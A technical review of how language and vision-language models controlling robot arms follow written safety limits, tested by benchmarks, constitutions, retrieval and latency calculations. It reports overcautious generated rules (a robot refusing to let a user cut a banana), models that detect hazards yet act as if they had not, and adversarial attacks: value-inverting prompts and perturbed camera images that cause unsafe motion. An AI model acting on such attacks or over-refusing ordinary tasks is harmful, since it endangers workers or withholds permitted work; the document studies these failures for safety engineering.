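Google DeepMind's robots come closest to using this kind of tool call in practice. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can trigger safety tool calls when someone comes too close, and developers could add a tool like get_speed_limit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a safety page for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

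A program that can calculate the limit can also impose it on the arm directly. The worker's protection then no longer depends on whether the planner calls the program. The call can still help the planner choose motions that the safety controller will not interrupt, and for that purpose it is the best of the four wordings. In a cell without a live distance measurement, anyone with a tape measure can at least check whether the arm obeyed the single number. Every distance here assumes the safety system's reaction time of 0.1 s, so all of them are probably too short if the planner itself has to notice the worker and order the stop.

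### Instructions about the robot's body

In published work, written limits mostly concern what the robot can lift and grip. The test by Jindal and colleagues has 164 images, each paired with an instruction about the robot's body or task. The model must point at the objects it may handle, and pointing at a forbidden object counts as a violation. The 2025 models violated the instruction in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

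The instructions fall into eight categories, including payload, gripper, workspace, temperature and tasks that need two arms. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1 and ISO/TS 15066 for these categories, but none covers distance from people, speed near people or contact force. The closest is the workspace limit, which confines the robot to a fixed volume so that it does not hit objects. A good score on this test is therefore not evidence that a model would respect the 1.09 m distance from people.

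Some instructions that are easy to write are hard for the model to apply. One describes the gripper as a simple clamp and forbids lifting objects whose off-centre weight would make them rotate out of it. To comply, the model has to judge from a picture where a hammer or a frying pan balances. The better models violated instructions about the gripper's shape and type most often.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, contains the same 10 kg and 20 kg instruction. The instruction is one of several layers, and the models can also trigger separate low-level systems, such as those for collision avoidance.

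### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a longer list of rules in ordinary language that a developer places at the start of the model's prompt. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version on a fleet of office robots. A language model proposed tasks for the robots, a second prompt was used to filter out unsuitable ones, and both prompts included the constitution. The constitution combined general rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with bans on handling sharp or electrical objects and a few facts about the robot's body.

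The payload limit in that constitution ruled out objects "heavier than a book", with the explanation that the robot cannot move a couch but can push plastic chairs. This limit is imprecise because books vary a great deal in weight. But the model had only a verbal description of the scene, and from "a couch" it could at least tell that the object was too heavy. A limit in kilograms is more exact, but it helps only if the planner can learn the object's weight.

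Ahn and colleagues measured the constitution's effect in five scenes that contained people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With it in the first prompt, 35 of 50 were. When the filter used it too, 30 tasks remained, and 25 of them were safe and feasible. In a sample from ordinary operation, the filter caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. The samples are small and the models old, but the constitution clearly helped but was not enough on its own. The robots also paused when the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, had physical emergency stop buttons, and worked within sight of a human supervisor unless their area was barricaded.

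In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) produced constitutions automatically. Given images of everyday scenes, a model described how things could go wrong and wrote rules to prevent it. Other steps merged and amended the rules. The researchers then compared 339 constitutions by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether instructions violated them and checking its answers against human judgments of whether the instructions were undesirable.

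The best constitution reached 84.3 percent agreement, against 58.6 percent for the model without one. Most of that gap comes from averaging an ordinary test with an adversarial one, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but to keep to its constitution if it had one. On the ordinary test, the best constitution scored 87.7 percent, a constitution that said only "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent, and the model without a constitution scored 83.6 percent. The model without a constitution also had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage. In ordinary use, then, most of the agreement came from the model's own judgment.

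The adversarial test is more encouraging for numerical limits. Long, specific constitutions held up better there than short, general ones. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because a model with inverted values can still apply a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, without judging what is good. The same should be true of "within 1.09 m". However, the best constitution was about 298,000 characters long, which slows every response. A different constitution, with only about 12,500 characters, scored 82.3 percent.

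None of the tested constitutions drew on the industrial standards, which Sermanet and colleagues mention only as a possible further source of rules. The omission shows in the wording of one generated rule, "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". In the example cell, "slowly" could mean 0.58 m/s, the contact limit for a chest, or 0.15 m/s, the cautious limit for a hand that the arm could trap against the bench. "Near" could mean any distance up to 1.09 m. Two models could both follow the rule and move the arm at speeds that differ about fourfold. An integrator who wants to keep such a rule should replace each vague word with a number and name the sensor or tool that supplies the measurement.

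Even exactly worded rules can be applied too broadly. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule required the robot to avoid door handles without adult supervision. That would severely limit most robots, although Sermanet and colleagues note that a hospital might want it.

### Retrieving the rule that applies

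A prompt that contains every rule for every task becomes long, and most of the rules are irrelevant at any given moment. Retrieval avoids this by searching a database for passages relevant to the current situation and adding only those to the prompt. *Safety-Aware LLM Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, a project with a simulated and a physical Franka arm, applies retrieval to the safety standards. It splits ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066 and three other standards into passages of about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) and stores them in a graph that links standards, requirements and limits.

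At run time, a vision-language model describes the scene, including how far away the person is. The system searches for passages that match the task, the distance and the scene. A second language model then reads these passages and outputs a speed limit, a force limit, a sequence of actions and a judgment on whether the task is safe. One available action adjusts the arm's speed, so this planner could act on a speed limit that varies.

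The developers describe four test scenarios, including one in which a worker 0.29 m away asks for a wrench and an assembly task with a worker 1.01 m away. They report that the system retrieved and applied the constraints correctly, but give no success rate, number of trials or comparison with a planner that lacked the database.

Retrieving a clause from the standards also cannot give the planner a speed for a worker at 1.01 m, because the standards contain only the formula. In the example cell the speed would be about 0.9 m/s, and an arm with weaker brakes would have to move more slowly. As with the paraphrased wording, the planner would still have to solve the formula and would lack the inputs. The search may also return the formula without the definitions of its terms, or miss the relevant passage altogether, whereas a rule kept permanently in the prompt is always there. A better database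 would hold the site's own derived limits, each stored with the task, tool and load for which the integrator calculated it.

Such a database would also reduce the copyright problem. ISO sells its standards under a copyright notice that forbids reproduction without permission. Loading a purchased copy into a database and sending passages to a hosted model with every request may well exceed what the buyer's licence allows, so an integrator should check the terms or ask ISO first. Copyright generally protects the wording of a text and not the facts or methods in it, so an integrator can usually write "1.09 m" and explain it in their own words. Copying the full table of limits for 29 body regions is riskier.

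### When rules conflict

If the worker in the example cell asks the arm to hand over a housing, the arm cannot do so without breaking the separation rule, which permits no motion within 0.36 m of a person. The standards allow the integrator to use power and force limiting for that task instead. The prompt therefore has to specify which limit applies to each task. If it only lists both limits, the planner will choose between them, and that choice should be made in the risk assessment.

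Ahn and colleagues ranked some of their rules: the robot must not injure a human, must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first rule, and must obey orders unless they conflict with either. They swapped Asimov's second and third laws because people might ask for something that would damage the robot. They did not rank the bans on sharp and electrical objects. An order to put a pair of scissors in a drawer breaks one of those bans but need not injure anyone or damage the robot, so under the ranking alone the robot should obey. However, the prompt also told the model not to propose tasks that violate any rule, which suggests that it should refuse.

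Sermanet and colleagues tried to prevent conflicts when merging rules by adding a rule only if it was new and caused no ethical conflict with the others. In their amendment step, a model generates a case that breaks a rule and then rewrites the rule to allow for it. This step is unsuitable for derived limits. An exception to the 1.09 m limit for urgent deliveries might look reasonable, but it would change the cell's safety concept without a new risk assessment.

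A planner can also conflict with the checks on its output if they use different rules. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving the same written safety policy to the planner and to three automated checks, which review the task, each action, and operations such as opening the gripper. However, a wrong number in the policy then affects the planner and all three checks.

For the example cell, a workable order of priority would put safety limits above user requests, use the stricter limit where two apply, and have the robot stop and ask when no permitted motion can complete the task. But if the arm has pinned a worker's hand to the bench, stopping keeps the hand trapped, so the integrator has to provide a way to release it that does not depend on the prompt.

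## Testing whether models obey written limits

After the integrator adds "do not move the arm while any person is within 1.09 m of any part of it" to the prompt, someone has to test whether the model obeys it. Most published tests give a planner a still picture and a written limit and record which objects it selects, which is easier to check. Few test whether the arm obeys the limit as it moves.

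### Choosing objects in a picture

The most detailed test of planners is ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints, the pointing test that Jindal and colleagues published in September 2025. A language model turned their categories of limits into concrete cases. Each case had an instruction (such as the 20 kg lifting limit), a scene designed to make that instruction hard to follow, and a request such as "Point to all objects you can safely lift". An image generator drew the scene, and human raters checked whether the picture contained at least one object that broke the limit. The researchers discarded cases on which fewer than 80 percent of the raters agreed.

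The model under test answers with pixel coordinates, and an answer counts as a violation if any point falls inside the box around a forbidden object. The score doesn't penalize excessive caution, so a model that never pointed at anything would have a perfect record. The score can also be too strict because the boxes are rectangles. A point on a permitted cup may count as a violation if the cup stands in front of a forbidden pan.

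Every picture contains a forbidden object, but a factory bench does not always have one. The violation rates of 38.6 to 75 percent therefore apply to hard cases rather than ordinary work, though they are still high. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rates are a baseline for late 2025.

The gripper limits that caused the most violations in the better models are also the most common type of instruction, with 37 of the 164. The percentages that Jindal and colleagues give for each type are shares of a model's violations, not failure rates. For both Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, the shares fit a total of 65 violations. Dividing each type's violations by its number of instructions gives an approximate failure rate for the four types reported for both models:

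| Type of limit | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper geometry and type | 37 | 46% | 35% |
| Material properties | 31 | 32% | 42% |
| Commonsense physicality | 26 | 38% | 42% |
| Safety and special conditions | 17 | 41% | 59% |

By this calculation, GPT-5 did best of the four types on gripper limits and worst on safety and special conditions, which seem to cover rules such as not touching plugged-in devices. That last type has only 17 instructions, so a few different answers would change the order. Claude Opus 4.1 also failed about half of the 20 instructions that combine several limits. That result matters more for an integrator, whose prompt will nearly always combine several.

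### Longer reasoning and 200 examples

Jindal and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. More reasoning reduced violations, especially in the smaller models, which are the ones fast enough to run on a robot. For the GPT models, raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not consistently reduce violations further.

Training helped more. The researchers trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier planner in the same series as ER 2, on 200 new pairs of images and limits. The training examples followed a fixed procedure of listing every object in the picture, marking each as permitted or forbidden, then pointing at the permitted ones. A second stage, reinforcement learning, penalised every answer that pointed at a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. Its general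 pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

One of the paper's examples suggests that some of the gain from training may come from learning the format of the test. The picture shows a climbing rope, part of which is smoking and glowing from friction. The instruction forbids touching anything hot from friction, and the request is to point to the items that "meet your constraints". Before training, the model correctly identified the hot section but pointed at it, because it took the request to mean the items that violate the limit. After training, it pointed at other objects. The training pairs came from the same process as the test pairs, which makes it more likely that the model learned the format. An integrator can avoid this failure with a plainer request, such as "point to the objects you may touch".

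### Newer planners

Google DeepMind has continued to report results under the name Safety Instruction Following. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) compared the model of that name, released in April 2026, with ER 1.5 and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash. Their examples of limits include not handling liquids and not picking up anything over 20 kg. ER 1.6 improved substantially on ER 1.5. It beat Gemini 3.0 Flash when the models answered by pointing, but lost to it when they answered by drawing boxes around objects. Both were very accurate when they answered in text.

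ER 2 followed in July 2026, and Hansen and Xu report that it outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models on the same benchmark. Neither announcement gives a violation rate in its text, and the benchmark now includes types of answers that the 2025 test lacked. There is clear improvement, but its size is uncertain, and neither announcement suggests that violations have stopped.

With ER 2, Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner in charge of an action model. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to a real cell than pointing is, because a motion does not happen if the planner declines to call the action model. If the example cell's prompt forbids lifting more than 10 kg and a worker asks for a 14 kg casting, the planner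 should make no call and explain why. Once the planner has made a call, though, the action model determines how the arm moves. Parada gives no scores in the announcement and refers readers to a separate safety technical report.

Resistance to malicious requests is another separate property. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that refuses nearly all malicious requests can still misjudge the weight of a casting that a worker asks for in good faith.

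### From words to motion

A model that behaves safely in text may not do so when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which seven frontier models received harmful instructions for a simulated robot. The models refused 73 percent of the time when a user made the request in text, 25 percent when they controlled the robot by writing programs, and 18 to 19 percent when they commanded gripper poses or joint angles directly. The experiment tested whether models refuse harmful orders, not whether they keep to limits during legitimate jobs. Still, an integrator who tests the planner in a chat window and then has it command the arm directly has tested a different behaviour from the one the cell relies on.

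*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates should not be taken as estimates for ordinary use.

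Tests on real robot arms have given similar results. In September 2026, the group Robocurve asked three models to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks with a pair of arms. In *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, Popular AI (2026) counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. One of the three models, MolmoAct2, was an action model. A model that outputs only motion has no obvious way to refuse in words, and an observer can't easily tell a refusal from a failed attempt.

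The route from planner to motor also affects what happens to a number in the prompt. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, distinguishes three routes, and a single robot may use all of them within one task:

- The planner calls a skill, such as an action model, which produces the motion. A speed limit gets through only if the planner repeats it in the call and the skill can act on it.
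- The planner sends targets to the robot's controller itself. It can keep a speed limit if the interface lets it set speeds.
- The planner writes a program that moves the robot. It can copy 0.5 m/s into the program as a constant, and the program will then apply that figure until the planner intervenes.

Having the model write a program is therefore probably the most dependable way to carry a number from the prompt to the arm, even though Sun and colleagues found far fewer refusals in programs than in text. But the constant in the program goes out of date when the worker moves, as does a limit fetched once from a tool, and the program may run several actions before the planner's next decision.

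Grid Robotics proposes that the planner check four things about each step: whether the robot accepted the request, whether the action ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether it satisfied the user. An arm that swung past a worker's head on its way to the right shelf could pass all four checks, unless the planner treats obeying the written safety limit as part of what the user wants.

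### Successful tasks that break limits

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine how often a successful motion is also safe. They used two existing simulator benchmarks, one with an arm at a table and the other with a mobile robot in a kitchen. Both benchmarks score only whether the robot completes its task. They ran 24 action models on the unchanged tasks, then evaluated the recorded motions for safety.

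The researchers used checkable rules, meaning limits written as formulas or logical conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false. The rules prohibited eight kinds of event. For example, the arm was not allowed to make contact with more than 200 N of force, push a neighbouring object more than 5 mm or tilt a carried object more than 15 degrees. If a task required one of these events, such as tilting a bottle to slide it into a wine rack, the researchers left out that rule.

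Fifteen of the models completed more than 90 percent of the table tasks but still broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of their runs. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke a rule, and models that succeeded more often were not safer. Across five models tested on the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 percent.

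The limits existed only in the scoring program and the models never received them, so breaking them was not disobedience. The figures describe how action models move by default, and so how much a written limit would have to change that behavior. They also depend on the tasks. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule was at fault.

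The 200 N ceiling is only loosely connected to the standard. Fan and colleagues call it a proxy for ISO/TS 15066, and their scenes included no people. A contact of 200 N would be within the limit for a brief blow to a free hand (280 N) but not for a clamped one (140 N). The simulator also computes short impacts imprecisely. In a small trial on a real arm, the researchers still found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

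When a model exceeded the force ceiling, the longest excess in a run typically lasted no more than 200 ms, with little warning in the force readings beforehand. A planner supervising the action model by looking at the scene about once a second would miss most of these peaks. Objects that the arm had displaced or tilted usually stayed that way for much longer, so a planner would have a better chance of noticing them.

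Fan and colleagues also used their scores for training. They took recorded runs of an action model called π0.5 and formed 607 pairs of successful attempts at the same task, one safe and one unsafe. They then trained the model to prefer the safe attempt, without giving it any limits in words. Averaged over three rounds of training, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, and task success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

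### Violations defined by distance and speed

People do appear in the scenarios of Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, whose definitions are closer to the standards. They define three kinds of violation, with reference to ISO/TS 15066:

- Critical: the arm holds a dangerous tool, such as a knife, and its end comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- Dangerous: the end of the arm, or an object it is moving, exceeds a set speed near a person.
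- Risky: the arm touches something on a list of forbidden objects.

A program can check all three from the robot's recorded state. The thresholds are symbols, so a user has to supply the numbers. In the example cell, the distance threshold would be 1.09 m at full speed. The definitions are simpler than the separation formula. They measure distance only from the end of the arm, which leaves out the elbow, and they treat distance and speed as separate limits. A fixed speed threshold cannot express that, in the example cell, 0.5 m/s is acceptable with a worker 0.69 m away but too fast with the worker at 0.60 m.

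Huang and colleagues used these definitions to build nine simulated scenarios. They attacked two action models by making small changes to the camera images, while the instructions stayed harmless, such as a request to cut an apple. The attacks caused critical violations in 52 percent of cases, dangerous ones in 67 percent and risky ones in 50 percent. These rates measure resistance to tampering, not obedience to a written limit. However, a check that covers only text would have missed these attacks because nothing in the instructions was wrong.

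### A number in the action model's instruction

None of these studies gave an action model a numerical speed or force limit in words and then measured whether the motion stayed within it. An integrator of the example cell would most want to see this test, because the action model produces the motion.

Models will probably do poorly on such tests. The models that Huang and colleagues attacked produce four values at each step: the change in the gripper's position along three axes, and whether the gripper is open or closed. None of these is a speed or a force. Speed depends on the size of each change and the number of steps per second, so 0.5 m/s corresponds to 50 mm per step at ten steps a second and 25 mm at twenty. To obey "no faster than 0.5 m/s", the model would need to have learned how its own step rate relates to metres per second. A force limit is even harder to obey, because how hard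 the arm presses depends on its controller and on what it touches. Fan and colleagues note that developers train such models to reproduce demonstrated movements or end points, not to keep contact forces down.

An integrator could run the missing test without anyone in the cell. The arm would repeat one task many times under four instructions: no limit, 0.5 m/s, 0.25 m/s, and the word "slowly". The integrator would log the speed of the fastest point on the arm and compare peaks rather than averages, since the limit applies at every moment. If both numbers produce the same speeds, the number has no effect. If 0.25 m/s and "slowly" produce the same speeds, the model has probably reacted to the general sense of the sentence and not to the value. The controller's own speed cap has to be well above both numbers during the test, or the log will reflect the cap instead of the model's response to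 the instruction.

### Why a limit fails

A model may violate a limit because it ignores the rule, misjudges the object, or cannot control the quantity the rule limits. These causes need different remedies, but a single violation rate does not distinguish them.

If a planner may lift at most 10 kg but chooses a 14 kg casting, the integrator can separate the first two causes by repeating the trial with the weight written next to the object's name. If the planner still chooses the casting, it is ignoring the rule, and clearer wording, a stated order of priority or further training may help. If it leaves the casting alone, it had misjudged the weight from the picture, so rewording the limit won't help and the planner needs a parts list or a scale. The high text scores of ER 1.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash suggest that misjudgment now explains many of the failures in pointing tests, and Bhamidipaty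 and colleagues found much the same with a simulated robot.

Some models still ignore the rule, however. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AgentSafe, a benchmark that uses 9,900 instructions to evaluate perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the tested agents detected a hazard but then planned or acted as if they had not, so better cameras would not have helped them.

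If the model can't control the quantity, as when an action model has no force output or a planner can't set the speed, no wording or parts list will help. The integrator has to give the model a way to set the quantity or impose the limit elsewhere, such as in the motion controller's speed setting.

### What pointing leaves out

A pointing test covers one real decision the planner makes in the example cell: which housing the action model should pick up. A planner that often points at forbidden objects will often make the wrong choice, so a poor score is a good reason to reject it for work that depends on such choices.

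A good score supports a much weaker conclusion. A model with no violations in 164 pictures could still have a true violation rate of up to about 1.8 percent on similar pictures, at 95 percent confidence. If the planner in the example cell chose 500 parts a shift from scenes that hard, that rate would mean about nine wrong choices per shift. The pictures are also synthetic, and the model answers once, with no deadline, about a scene that doesn't change while it reasons.

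The 1.09 m separation limit has to hold throughout the motion. A planner may point at the right housing, and the action model may pick it up correctly, while the arm passes 0.3 m from a worker who was 2 m away when the camera took the picture. To respect the limit, the planner would need the worker's distance at each moment, early enough for the arm to stop. Zhu and colleagues built the RoboRisk benchmark to assess robots controlled by such planners, because earlier studies had dealt mainly with the safety of the task.

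## Checking whether the model can measure distance and react in time

A planner that follows the 1.09 m rule can still let the arm hit a worker if it estimates 1.3 m when the worker is 0.9 m away, or if it detects the worker's movement a second late. A safety-rated laser scanner measures distance directly, and its manufacturer states its error and response time. A planner with only a camera has to infer the distance from an image, and nobody guarantees a maximum error or response time for that estimate.

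### Distance, speed and force from a camera

The best current models are fairly good at estimating depth, the distance from the camera to a point in the picture. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on controlled scenes with known distances. GPT-6 Astra's depth estimates were off by 10.4 percent on average and Gemini 4 Argon's by 29.9 percent. For a worker 1.09 m from the camera, those errors would be about 0.11 m and 0.33 m. The example cell allows 0.20 m for intrusion and both position errors together, so Astra's average error would fit but Gemini's would not. However, the allowance also has to cover errors larger than the average, and the average gives little indication of how large those can be.

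The direction of the error also matters. Gemini 4 Argon consistently underestimated depth, and a planner that places people closer than they are will stop the arm too often but rarely too late. Rescaling the estimates for each scene using the true distances reduced Gemini's error to 6.5 percent and Astra's to 3.8 percent. An integrator could probably get part of that gain by having the model estimate a few measured distances in the cell, then scaling its later estimates by the ratio of true to estimated distance. That ratio may change with the view, so the integrator would need to check the correction from every camera position.

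The separation rule concerns the gap between a person and the nearest part of the arm. *Metric-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of measurement from single indoor images, found that models were much worse at estimating distances between objects than at estimating depth. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on distances in indoor video. It scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 means consistently close to the true value. Adding the camera's optical parameters to the prompt as text lowered the score to 0.17. The model scored 0.94 when it could instead call programs that located objects in three dimensions and calculated the gap, but those programs were given perfect object positions.

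A range sensor can help measure distance. For outdoor objects, *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026) reports a mean error of 0.20 m for a vision-language model combined with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The error was 2.05 m for a method that relied on images. Even the smaller average error would use up the example cell's whole allowance.

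To judge speed, a model has to compare images taken at different times, and it does this much better when the camera stays still. With a fixed camera, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon detected all 50 object movements that Huang and colleagues showed them. When the camera's viewpoint also changed a lot, Astra missed 26 of the 50 and Gemini missed 37. A camera on the arm's wrist moves whenever the arm does, so it is poorly suited to telling whether a worker is walking toward the robot.

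Force is even harder to judge, because a gripper pressing a hand against the bench with 280 N probably looks much the same as one pressing with 140 N, the clamping limit. Force sensors or the arm's joint torques can provide the measurement, and a developer can pass it to the planner through a tool, but the contact will have happened by the time the planner reads it.

### Recognising a collision

A monitor might not need exact distances if it could tell that the robot was about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this ability. It defines collision grounding as connecting what the cameras show to the robot's actual body, surroundings and movement to infer present or imminent contact. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, has 2,940 simulated indoor episodes in which a mobile robot follows a walking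 person or shares a room with one while both move objects. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on human judgment of the images.

The researchers used 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In one task, the model had to classify the robot as moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching a person. In the other, it had to warn of a collision, with human contact between 0.17 and 0.67 s away. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, varying the camera positions and adding depth images in several forms.

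The score, Macro-F1, balances missed events against false alarms and gives the three possible answers equal weight. The best model results were 56 percent for recognising the current state and 51 percent for early warning. A human expert who saw views from all the cameras scored 74 and 75 percent. Averaged over models and inputs, the models correctly identified 39 percent of the clips in which the robot was touching a person and 57 percent of those in which it was about to. Their lowest result was 21 percent, for clips in which the robot was touching furniture or walls. The expert also found those clips hard when limited to the cameras on the robot and the person, because light contact leaves no visible trace.

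Depth images did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models did not relate the depth values to the size of the robot's body or the camera's position on it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms than the two general models but did not score better overall.

With all camera views, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm in 74 percent of the near misses, in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 m of each other without touching. TouchSafeBench counts these as false alarms. In the example cell, though, an arm moving at full speed has to stop when a person comes within 1.09 m, whether or not contact would have followed. Some of the alarms would therefore have been correct there, but the missed contacts would still be errors.

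Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking around a mobile robot, where a motion-capture system had measured the distances. The task was to determine whether the robot was within 1 m of the person wearing the camera. The model's answers were correct for 52 percent of the 50 clips, which is no better than guessing. In 8 of the 25 clips where the robot was that close, the model classified the situation as safe. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measurements (r = 0.24), and for 6 of the 20 frames where the true distance was above 2 m, its estimate was below 1 m.

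Yet in 49 of the 50 clips, the model applied the 1 m rule correctly to its own distance estimates. The estimates were wrong, so rewording the rule would not have helped. The model would have scored almost perfectly on a test that checked only whether its answers followed from its stated reasoning.

GPT-5.5 did better, at 66 percent, when predicting an approach from frames half a second apart, presumably because the movement was easier to see. But a model that needs a second of footage to recognise an approach will react late when someone suddenly turns toward the arm. The models in this study are a generation older than Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, whose depth estimates are probably better. Nobody has yet shown that better depth estimates lead to equally large gains in recognising collisions.

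### Halting for a person

Google DeepMind tests its planners on the Human Proximity benchmark, which covers detecting people near the robot. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 made significant gains on it and outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) also reports significant gains in "human safety monitoring". The demonstration in which ER 2 halts a humanoid shows that the planner can issue a stop command in response to a person's presence. To judge whether it could keep the 1.09 m distance in the example cell, an integrator would also need to know how close the person was when the robot stopped, how long the stop took and how often it failed, but neither text gives these figures.

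On 30 July 2026, Parada described bringing the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close as "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". The standards do require that stop, but they also require a calculated distance and a reliable safety function to carry it out. ER 2's own model card, which has the same date as Parada's announcement, bans safety-critical use. It is a better guide to ER 2 than Google DeepMind's statement that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature, because that statement comes from an undated page about Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model family from September 2025.

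### What a delay costs in metres

The model's delay counts in full toward the reaction time, T_r. With the example cell's other values unchanged, the separation formula reduces to

S = 1.6(T_r + 0.3) + 1.0·T_r + 0.15 + 0.20 = 2.6·T_r + 0.83

with T_r in seconds and S in metres. The table compares the original safety system with total reaction times of 1 s and 20 s. The longer one is roughly the delay that Zhu and colleagues met in *LEASH* when a general-purpose model reviewed the robot's actions.

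| Part of the distance | 0.1 s | 1 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm is still | 0.64 m | 2.08 m | 32.48 m |
| Arm's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 1.00 m | 20.00 m |
| Arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.09 m** | **3.43 m** | **52.83 m** |

The 53 m is partly an artefact, because an arm bolted to a bench cannot travel 20 m toward anyone, but the person's 32 m is realistic. If a worker starts 1.09 m from the arm and both move toward each other, they make contact after about 0.4 s. A planner that takes 20 s, or even 1 s, is too slow to help prevent that contact.

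Model developers usually report average response times, but the distance has to be sufficient every time someone approaches. Suppose the planner processes a new camera image once a second and takes 0.5 s to order a stop. The order comes 0.5 s after a worker steps forward if the step is just before an image is taken, but 1.5 s after if the step is just after one. The average delay of 1 s gives a required distance of 3.43 m, but the 1.5 s delay requires 4.73 m.

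Occasional slow responses are a bigger problem. If one response in a hundred takes 5 s because the network or server is busy, the average rises by less than 0.05 s, but the required separation between the arm and anyone approaching during that response is almost 14 m. In a cell where people approach the arm 200 times a shift, this would happen about twice a shift.

### Judging the last moment to act

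Even an instant answer can come too late if the model misjudges when it has to act. Besides their pointing test, Jindal and colleagues built 287 generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, based on injury reports from American hospitals. About a third show a realistic injury, and the rest show scenes that only look as if they might lead to one. The model had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury, and the researchers compared its answer with the judgment of five people.

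Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in September 2025, was off by 0.75 s on average. It came within half a second of the human answer in 56 percent of the videos. The human answers were somewhat uncertain, since the researchers kept videos where the raters' times had a standard deviation of up to 1 s. Gemini 2.5 Pro named a moment slightly before the human average more often than GPT-5 did, which is safer. If a model is 0.75 s late in the example cell, the person and the arm move another 1.95 m closer together. The models also judged finished recordings, whereas a planner in a cell has to decide before it can see how the scene ends.

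For ER 2, Hansen and Xu report a mean error of 0.96 s in finding the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 identified the event correctly in 91.3 percent of cases. This test concerns task progress rather than injuries, so the figure does not mean that ER 2 is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a planner that responds in under a second can still be about a second off in its timing, and this error can add to the response delay.

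### Thinking while people keep walking

Many simulated tests pause the world while the model computes its next action, but *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps it moving. Its simulated robot delivers packages along 36 city routes among pedestrians, vehicles and loose objects. At each step, a vision-language model uses camera images to choose whether to move up to 4 m, turn or wait. The researchers ran eight models on the most crowded version of each route, once with the world paused during the model's computation and once with it moving.

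| Per run, averaged over eight models | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions during the robot's own actions | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The robot stands still while the model decides, so most of the twelvefold rise in collisions came from people or objects running into it, and the simulator could count one long contact several times. The last row is more relevant to a factory arm, which the action model may keep moving while the planner is still running. Collisions during the robot's own actions nearly doubled, probably because the robot was acting on pictures that were already out of date. The prompt also differed in the moving world, where it included a warning about delay and advice to make shorter moves, but the models still collided more.

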